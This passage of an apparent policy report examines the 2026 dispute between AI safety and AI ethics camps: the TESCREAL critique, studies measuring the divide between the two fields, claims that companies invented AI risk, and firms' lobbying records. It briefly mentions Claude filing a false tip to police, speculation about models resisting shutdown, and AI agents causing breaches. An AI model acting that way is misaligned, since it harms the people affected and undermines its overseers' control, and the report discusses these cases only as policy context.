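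Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a different historical point in a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. Journalists had asked her about a schism between AI safety and AI ethics, a word that implies one group has split. Bender objected that the two had never been a single group.

She is right that the communities were separate, since the people who investigated St George's had nothing to do with Yudkowsky's mailing list. Their subjects are harder to separate. Wiener wrote about unemployed factory workers as well as runaway machines, and the Serbelloni group's 1972 list of risks included both surveillance and loss of control. The two communities later took up different parts of these early concerns.

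### Did safety advocates displace them?

Bender and Gebru were two of the four authors of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which appeared at FAccT in 2021. They argued that ever-larger language models consumed a great deal of energy and absorbed prejudices from more text than anyone could check. The models also produced fluent sentences that readers would mistake for the work of a mind. Gebru had by then lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. (She says Google fired her, and Google said she resigned.)

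In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. The paper's four authors replied within days. They welcomed a few of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but said that fearmongering overshadowed them. They argued that the harm came from companies' choices, and that companies should have to document their training data and answer for what they release. They had good reason to be annoyed, because their paper warned against seeing minds in language models and the letter cited it to support a claim about the models' intelligence.

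Gebru described the wider change in a 2023 conversation with Émile Torres, published as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her about a talk by Peter Thiel at an effective altruism conference. The acquaintance said that even a minuscule chance of extinction by AI outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but she could ignore it because many of her colleagues laughed at such ideas. By 2023 she no longer could, because people with these views were funding and building the most prominent systems. She said they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

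Greenwood (2026) makes the same complaint through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. In Greenwood's scenario, the government ignores aviation engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The satire works well as a complaint about who gets hired, but as an argument about AI it relies on the disputed premise that loss of control is as unlikely as a dog with thumbs.

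The evidence for displacement is strongest for political attention. In 2023 governments held summits and hearings about extinction, which they had never done before. There is also a large funding gap. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations, while Coefficient Giving alone spent about 95 times as much on AI safety work in 2025. But the gap doesn't show that AI safety took money from ethics work. Without AI safety to fund, Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, might have bought more malaria nets rather than paid for audits of facial recognition.

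Safety advocates have not driven the critics' subject out of computer science. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Including FAccT and another conference devoted to AI ethics raised the ethics total a little.

### From eugenics to AGI, link by link

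Gebru and Torres set out the eugenics account in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024). The same special issue included the study of AI safety by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors. In their introduction to the issue, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals will print.

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were an early libertarian branch of transhumanism, singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, and cosmists want transformed minds to spread through space. Gebru recalls that she and Torres coined the word because they could hardly mention Nick Bostrom without listing most of these affiliations, which kept them from getting to their point.

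*The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Gebru and Torres, draws on histories of eugenics, reports on who funded whom, and the writings of leading figures, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025). Their history begins with Francis Galton, who published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none. California sterilised people by force under a programme that ran from 1909 to 1979.

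The next figure in this history is the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that humanity could "transcend itself" and called this belief transhumanism. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Once genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a generation, a second wave of eugenicists presented enhancement as a personal choice. Gebru and Torres place modern transhumanists in this wave, starting with the Extropy Institute in 1988. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

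The next links in this history are people and funding. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement before founding his institute. Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and hoped to build a "transhuman" version. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section, adds that DeepMind's founders approached Thiel after a 2010 conference on the singularity. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

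Gebru and Torres also say the seven ideologies share a history and membership, a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. The table separates documented links from those based on similarity or inference.

| Link | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to transhumanism | Huxley promoted both, and later transhumanists claimed him as a forerunner | Documented, although modern transhumanists reject state control over who has children |
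| Transhumanism to AI safety | Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to transhumanist groups before they founded institutes | Documented |
| AI safety to AI companies | Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried funded both | Documented |
| Paradise and apocalypse | Leading figures predict one or the other | Resemblance, which many religions and political movements share |
| Discriminatory attitudes | Racist messages on a 1990s mailing list, and praise for Charles Murray, who wrote about race and IQ | Documented for individuals; quotations can't show how common the attitudes are |
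| These ideologies drive the race to AGI | An inference from the other links | Unproved; profit and rivalry with China would also explain a race |

In 2023, Bostrom apologised for a 1996 mailing-list message in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent and used a racial slur. An institution whose founder wrote this should expect questions about whom it hires and whose interests it studies. But the message doesn't show what most AI safety researchers believe, and many of them were children in 1996 or not yet born.

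Gebru herself pointed out a weakness in the claimed line of descent from eugenics. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle, and it connects the other ideologies to eugenics. Gebru then said that the part made up of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism "does not have to be transhumanist". Those three groups matter most in disputes over AI laws. She thought all seven ideologies shared the habit of trying to maximise some quantity. Torres's other argument about effective altruism is that Peter Singer, who inspired its founders, co-wrote a 1985 book defending infanticide for some disabled babies. That is a good reason for disabled people to distrust the movement, but it shows a likeness to eugenics rather than descent from it.

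The goal of building thinking machines also predates Huxley's essay. Turing was arguing for thinking machines in 1950. In 1955 John McCarthy and others proposed a workshop on machines that could do what only people could then do, and named the field artificial intelligence. Transhumanists may have helped to revive the goal in the 2000s, when most researchers had given it up as embarrassing, but they did not invent it. AI risk concern did not grow out of eugenics either, since Samuel Butler wrote about machines replacing people six years before *Hereditary Genius* was published.

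Guides to the bundle can also make ties look closer than they were. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Elon Musk's company. Globaia explains in a note that the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. A reader who skims the list could think that an effective altruist funder paid Musk's company.

### Replies to the paper

Ozy Brennan's essay in Asterisk, "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle", mainly disputes that the seven ideologies form a single bundle, though Brennan concedes more than the title suggests. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants may spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. An outsider can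 therefore learn something from a word for what Yudkowsky and Andreessen share.

Brennan objects that Torres treats this shared background as a shared creed and blames everyone who has it for its most alarming thought experiments. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that torturing one person would be better than putting dust specks in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Philosophers of many schools pose such puzzles without acting on them, and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads them to something monstrous. According to Brennan, the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years.

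This is mostly right, but Brennan goes too far in writing that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", since the weight people give to future generations affects how much delay they will accept.

Scholars who share the critics' doubts about AGI have also objected that the critics can make their target seem too uniform. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, names Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk making it seem "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is". The study traces this to the lack of any agreed definition of AGI. Torres could answer that related groups can still disagree. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page quotes Torres as writing that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

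One recent quarrel, however, is hard to fit into the TESCREAL bundle. A week after Coxon resigned, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, called him a long-time "doomer" whose network had planned the publicity. If so, Coxon's fear didn't come from his work, and his resignation is weaker evidence than it first seemed, although Goertzel accepts that the fear is heartfelt. Goertzel is a cosmist, the C in TESCREAL, and he was attacking effective altruism, the E and A. The label may describe hopes the two men share, but readers can't use it to predict which laws either would support.

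#### Would descent matter?

Even if every link in this history held, no one could tell from it whether a model will resist being switched off. Galton also introduced the idea of correlation, and two later eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, developed much of modern statistics. Buolamwini and Gebru could compare error rates between groups partly because of this tradition, and its connection to eugenics doesn't make their results less valid.

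The history can still affect which questions people ask. A company that measures progress by how far its models exceed human intelligence has to decide what counts as intelligence. Eugenicists made that decision badly, with terrible results, so it is reasonable to examine what today's tests leave out and whom they favour, though the examination might find nothing wrong.

### The demand for well-defined systems

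The paper's policy advice doesn't depend on the history. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" instead of an all-knowing system. An engineer who builds a tool to detect one crop disease can say what it should do, test it on diseased and healthy plants, and tell farmers when not to use it. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine meant to do everything. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, which Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems and more. It produced so much authoritative-sounding nonsense that Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

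Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police supports this argument, because Anthropic's instructions hadn't ruled out submitting forms. People who fear extinction make a very similar argument, that nobody can test a general system for every situation it will meet. Developers can reply that they test general models for particular dangers, such as help with weapons. Those tests reduce some risks but leave other uses untested. Supporters of the advice seldom discuss how much it would prohibit. Taken literally, it would rule out most of what the leading AI companies sell, which makes it more restrictive than any bill now before Congress.

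Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including "Stochastic Parrots" co-author Margaret Mitchell, argue against AGI as a research goal on other grounds. They think the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give good reasons for the goals they choose. A legislator could accept this argument without knowing the history involving Julian Huxley.

#### London, Brussels and Washington

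Critics pressed for attention to present harms at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Just before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it focused on remote risks and excluded the workers and communities that AI already affected. Vice President Kamala Harris also raised present harms in London on the first day. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley mentioned bias and privacy, but dealt mainly with the most capable models.

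The European Union's AI Act began closer to what the critics wanted. The first draft, in 2021, regulated AI systems by their use, with strict duties for software used in hiring, credit and policing. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, and companies wanted them regulated lightly. In April 2023 Gebru and dozens of other experts signed a policy brief arguing that the Act should cover these models. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter she had just criticised, was lobbying for the same thing. The final Act of 2024 keeps the rules on uses and adds duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

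In the United States, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) put protection from algorithmic discrimination near the top of its list of principles, but it had no legal force. Colorado passed a law on such discrimination in 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead focus on catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI's effects on society. Bender has made a related criticism of the press. In her podcast's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she cited a *Time* article on an "extinction-level" threat as an example of coverage that places every opinion somewhere between doomer and booster. That range leaves out people exploited in making AI or harmed by its use. A legislator who relied on such coverage might never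 learn that a law like Colorado's was an option.

### Have opponents of regulation borrowed from them?

Many attacks on effective altruism in 2026 sound like Gebru and Torres. The clearest borrowing is Petti's use of their acronym in *Reason*. Shyam Sankar's essay describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes", much as Gebru and Torres do, but he complains that effective altruists put humanity before America. Gebru's complaint is nearly the opposite, that they care about humanity in the abstract and neglect the people around them.

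Other writers trace the money but show no sign of having been influenced by the critics. Strom (2026), on the conservative site HotAir, called Bankman-Fried the "spiritual (and financial) godfather" of Anthropic. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown, run through political committees, charities and research groups. Politico's reporting in 2023 and Bankman-Fried's trial made these connections common knowledge, so two writers can describe the same network without one having read the other.

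Some opponents of regulation tell a history that casts the ethics critics as villains too. Foundation for Freedom Online calls some AI safety experts "regulatory migrants" from the study of disinformation, and likens the field's growth to that of a "censorship industry". *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* counts people worried about "algorithmic bias" among the factions that want to cripple AI through regulation, and says that in practice they want to censor chatbots. These opponents would reject Colorado's law as readily as California's. Ethics critics who enjoy seeing effective altruists attacked are unlikely to gain much if these opponents win.

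Writers on the left meanwhile used the critics' ideas for their original purpose. On 17 September, Maréchal (2026) warned in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* that the economy now rested on "cult-like beliefs". Her main example was SpaceX's pitch to investors. She described AGI as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings, which makes AGI easier to dismiss. OpenAI's charter defines it only as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and that version needs a more careful answer.

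In October, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It* (Wallens, 2026) went further, arguing that warnings from inside the companies conceal reactionary aims. Neither motive would explain why Coxon left his job.

The acronym has even been used to explain the administration's conduct. On 16 September an account linked to the Department of War declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". In *P(doom)*, an article for Imperial College London's student newspaper, Mathur (2026) introduced readers to the seven ideologies to explain how this had come about. The ideologies help to explain who effective altruists are, but not why the department attacked them, which had more to do with Anthropic and a possible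 slowdown.

### How far apart the two fields are

Two recent studies tried to measure the divide with counts rather than rely on impressions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined how broad safety research is in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, with a cutoff of 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from influential work. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted these into eight types of risk.

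The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can, for example, make a classifier fail when an image is slightly blurred. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering, and that presenting it as a fight against extinction drives away researchers and makes sceptics resist useful measures.

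The review's search terms partly produced this result. A search for "robust" returns many papers on blurred images, whose authors may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on extinction appears. The review shows how much research fits a broad definition of safety, but it doesn't measure how people who call their work AI safety spend their time, or how far they are from the ethics critics.

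Roytburg and Miller tried to measure that distance. They started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and also passed a check by a language model. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They labelled a paper "pure" if its keywords came from only one list and "mixed" otherwise, and labelled each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label, and called the divide "structural".

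The figure is weaker evidence of a divide than it looks because of how the labels were defined. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them mixed. The map therefore cannot show a direct link between the two pure groups, however often their members collaborate. In the same data, 51% of these authors were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities.

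Roytburg and Miller also report that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. The figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and not from any dispute between the fields. Path length is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The labelling problem affects this comparison too. The fields are probably somewhat separate, but the study doesn't establish how separate.

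It also does not show that the divide has shaped policy. Roytburg and Miller say that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, but the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, discussed bias, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control. They also trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which leaves out Wiener, whom both fields could claim as a forerunner.

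### Allies who don't trust each other

There are signs that the two sides are moving closer. *The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, reports that ethicists increasingly share safety concerns and that safety advocates now take social problems more seriously. It expresses hope for a "united front" and warns that governments and companies increasingly favour acceleration. The joint letter to the Senate in September was a practical example. Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute didn't need to agree about extinction, because both had state laws to protect. A federal override could wipe out rules on hiring software as well as rules on frontier models.

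Even Torres now shares some of the alarm. In October, Torres described a "potentially catastrophic wave" of attacks by hackers using AI in *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (2026), and quoted warnings from Sam Altman and an Anthropic security official. Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky's institute wants. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce a moratorium without the threat of force that Torres condemns when Yudkowsky proposes it.

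Agreement on policy hasn't produced trust. Two weeks later, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" to influence young progressives entering Congress after the midterm elections. If it succeeds, some new members may hear from Torres, who also wants a pause, that the other people asking for one belong to a dangerous cult.

Safety advocates have given others reasons for distrust. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field excluded the public "by design", preferring long blog posts and private meetings with officials. It argues that many people are angry about AI because it seems unfair and demoralising, and that safety advocates may have to give up some control of the story to win their support. That would be a concession, because a campaign led by angry workers might care more about wages than about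 superintelligence.

Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, asks for concessions more bluntly. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect* on 25 November, Hauser (2026) argues that people who truly fear extinction should be willing to sacrifice other preferences to prevent it. He compares them to patients who accept chemotherapy despite losing hair and muscle, the Russians who burned their own food supplies in 1812 to starve Napoleon's army, and firefighters who knock down part of a building to save the rest. He concludes that safety advocates and their effective altruist funders should accept policies they would otherwise dislike if those policies would hold AI back.

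This is a fairer test than asking where the advocates' ideas came from, because it judges them by what they do. A donor who fears extinction but opposes any measure that would lower the value of AI shares needs to explain why. Failing the test would show a lack of conviction, but it wouldn't make the danger any smaller. Advocates can also reject particular demands and still pass, if they can show that those demands wouldn't reduce the risk.

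Hauser's test also applies to the ethics critics. A limit on training ever-larger models would slow the growth in energy use and unchecked data that "Stochastic Parrots" warned about in 2021. Critics who still want to slow that growth have a reason to support such a limit, even when effective altruists propose it.

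## The claim that AI companies invented the danger

Some critics point to what AI companies gain from fear of AI and conclude that the companies made up the danger. In one version, talk of extinction is marketing, because a product that could kill everyone must be very powerful. In the other, it is an attempt at regulatory capture, meant to frighten legislators into passing rules that shut out rivals. These strategies are aimed at different audiences and can conflict, because a warning that persuades legislators may cost investors money.

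### Fear as advertising

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, sums up the marketing argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The technology critic Paris Marx likewise argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour also thinks the danger gives companies an excuse to carry on, because they can say that less careful people would otherwise build the technology first.

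An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first refused to release in full because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The refusal got far more attention than the model alone would have. OpenAI released the full version that November, and no flood of fake news followed.

Serazio thinks a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, and Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Both describe companies profiting from a belief, which is a much weaker claim than that companies invented it. Seymour also makes an objection unrelated to motives, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, so it can't develop a drive to preserve itself. The usual answer is that a chess program has no inner life either but still beats people who try to stop it winning.

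If fear sells AI, we would expect companies to use it in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the advertisements he describes, AI organises book clubs and helps write children's fan letters. He could reply that the commercials make a frightening technology seem friendly, but if frightening and reassuring messages both count as marketing, almost anything a company says would seem to count.

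Investors' behaviour is mixed evidence for this claim. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, suspects that the warnings are convenient for the companies, but acknowledges that AI shares fell while the warnings were in the news. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". But Anthropic went public and raised a record sum two months after its chief executive had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet. Its investors may have found the danger impressive, or they may not have believed in it.

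### Fear as a bid for rules

Regulation can favour large companies because many of its costs don't depend on size. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million. A licensing requirement can do more damage, since a company that can't get a licence can't sell anything. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of scheming to use regulation in this way.

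Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in The American Prospect, suspect a different scheme. They suggest that the real reason for the calls to slow down could be that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending investors' money very quickly. A company that cut its spending alone would fall behind, but if all the leading companies slowed together, each could save money and keep its place. Amodei had proposed that the companies coordinate, and Wimbish and Dayen saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to regulate themselves. They call this "cartelization".

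The word is harsh but not absurd, because companies that agree to limit how fast their products improve are restricting competition, whatever their reasons. The financial motive is less clear. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, so it would presumably like lower costs. But it also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. It would owe much of that money even if it trained fewer models, and it needs its revenue to keep growing to pay it. A slowdown might therefore make its finances worse.

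### Huang's suspicions and Nvidia's interest

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made both kinds of accusation. Bomey (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, that Huang had dismissed the latest fears as a way for the cybersecurity industry to get new business. Later that month, Huang told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him given who was making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He added that he didn't know their motives, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

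Huang's reasoning works only if companies have no innocent reason to carry on, and Coxon had offered one, that they expect competitors to go faster if they stop. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies made the same point in a letter, which the journalist Ezra Klein put to Huang in an interview. Huang replied that competition doesn't force anyone to release a product before testing it. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also said it was new to him that company heads wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules to slow down.

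Huang told CBS that the companies weren't really asking for more laws but "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". This is his strongest point, at least on antitrust, because Amodei's plan did ask for government help where competition law stood in the way. Huang wants the authorities to apply existing law before anyone writes new rules for AI. 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese report on the Klein interview, adds that Huang said he opposed exemptions from liability rather than regulation itself. Huang also supported outside safety auditors, and said that if companies can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

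Taken literally, that is stricter than any bill in Congress. But it applies only if companies have lost control, and Huang thinks they don't have to lose it. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents him as hardening his position, from telling companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control to putting the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. The two statements are compatible, since someone can think a danger is imaginary and still tell people who believe in it to stop. Huang's estimate of zero is as much a personal judgement as Hubinger's 10%.

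Nvidia's interest is at least as large as Anthropic's. It supplies the chips for much of the industry, so a slowdown in AI development would probably mean fewer orders. Export controls also limit its sales, and *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) reports that Huang argued in the same interview that banning chip exports could hurt American companies. His advice on safety would also be good for Nvidia's business, since he expects the computing power used for evaluating models to grow as much as tenfold, and much of that would run on Nvidia's chips. By October, Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (Hong, 2026). If selling protection against a danger discredits a company's warnings about it, Nvidia's own work on the problem is suspect too.

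None of this makes Huang wrong, but legislators should discount his reassurance for the same reasons they discount Amodei's alarm. His reassurance matters more than most executives' opinions because, as Donevan, Ermyas and Summers (2026) put it in *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump*, he has the president's ear.

Huang also complains that predictions of doom are "hurtful" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*) and that alarmism is damaging the industry. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are marketing. One company could gain from a fear that harms the rest, but then the warnings would be much less effective as advertising than critics suppose.

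### The same suspicion on the left

Many people who share Huang's suspicion want more regulation. Natasha Lennard argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid AI's known harms at a time of growing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Karl Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, which is that the regulators who should protect the public no longer function. Marx thinks the companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat. Like Huang, and in almost the same words, Wimbish and Dayen ask for existing laws to be enforced, but they mean using antitrust law against large technology companies. Such enforcement might work against Huang, since American officials agreed in 2024 that the Justice Department should lead any antitrust inquiry into Nvidia.

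The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and the public's awe of clever men. The essay appeared in October in the British magazine Prospect. Its subheading calls AI's threat to humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", but Ball points out that the warnings are not new, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking. He says journalists assumed that people who make the technology must know best and hardly asked where the claims came from.

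Ball is right that building a model doesn't make someone an expert on the fate of humanity. But the industry doesn't control what happens to the story, although "imposed" suggests that it does. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that opens by citing AI executives' warnings and would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the effective altruists' forum. The bill would also restrict chip exports. Companies using the warnings as marketing would not have chosen that result. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* criticises Sanders from the left for repeating the warnings, and argues that the real danger is financial.

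### What the founders wrote before they had products

The claim that AI companies invented the danger is wrong because warnings about it predate them. Wiener published his in 1960, fifty years before the founding of DeepMind, the oldest of the three leading AI companies. Fear of AI may have helped to create the companies, and their early documents mostly support this.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At the time he ran a start-up investment programme and had no AI company to promote. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology, and hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". By the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI and counted himself among the good guys. The posts show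 that his fear came before the company, but also that his idea of regulation favoured some developers from the start.

Emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show the same mixture. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Both men were worried about DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. OpenAI began that December as a non-profit and had no commercial product until 2020, but it needed donors and researchers. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. OpenAI's leaders were evidently capable of using a principle for publicity,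 and they may have used their fears the same way.

Seymour accepts that fears about the dangers of AI were part of the justification for founding OpenAI. That is consistent with his argument about hype, but not with the idea that the company made up the danger to sell chatbots.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei had been writing about safety since at least 2016, when he was at Google and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper was about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to, and deliberately avoided extreme scenarios. Anthropic didn't mention extinction either when it announced its first funding in May 2021. It promised research on reliable and steerable systems and reported $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, who had worried about extinction for years. Fear of AI did help Anthropic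 raise money, but from people who were already afraid. TechCrunch reported that when Anthropic approached ordinary investors in 2023, it told them in its presentation that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That claim about beating competitors is much closer to normal salesmanship than to a warning.

The evidence is thinner for DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, said in a 2011 interview posted on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board. But Demis Hassabis, who led it, mainly described its purpose as solving intelligence and using it for science, and no founding document comparable to Altman's emails shows that he started the company to prevent a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter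 Thiel, and James Ball (2025) recalls in *The end is nigh* that Altman has credited him with a critical role in OpenAI's story too. So someone who spent two decades warning about superintelligence helped start two of the companies now trying to build it. This is embarrassing for people who fear AI, but it means that their fear influenced the industry before companies could make use of it.

### Which laws the companies supported

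The capture theory predicts that companies which warn about AI will ask for heavy rules, especially ones that are harder on their rivals. The table gives their positions on some of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | Played little part | Lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk | Google and Microsoft lobbied for similar changes |
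| California SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed it; Musk supported it |
| Federal moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Opposed | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | Did not endorse; wanted compliance with other rules to be enough | Technology trade groups opposed it |
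| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported the final version | Supported the final version | A super PAC funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz attacked its sponsor |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Opposed | Supported | |

OpenAI's record does not fit the theory well. In May 2023 Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models, as a company seeking regulatory capture would want. But OpenAI was also lobbying for lighter rules in Brussels at the time, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Most large AI companies have fought binding rules, as large companies usually do.

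The Illinois bill supports Huang's version instead. According to Wired, SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes caused by their models if they had published safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly. A company that had warned of catastrophe backed the bill, which would have limited what the company might have to pay if one occurred.

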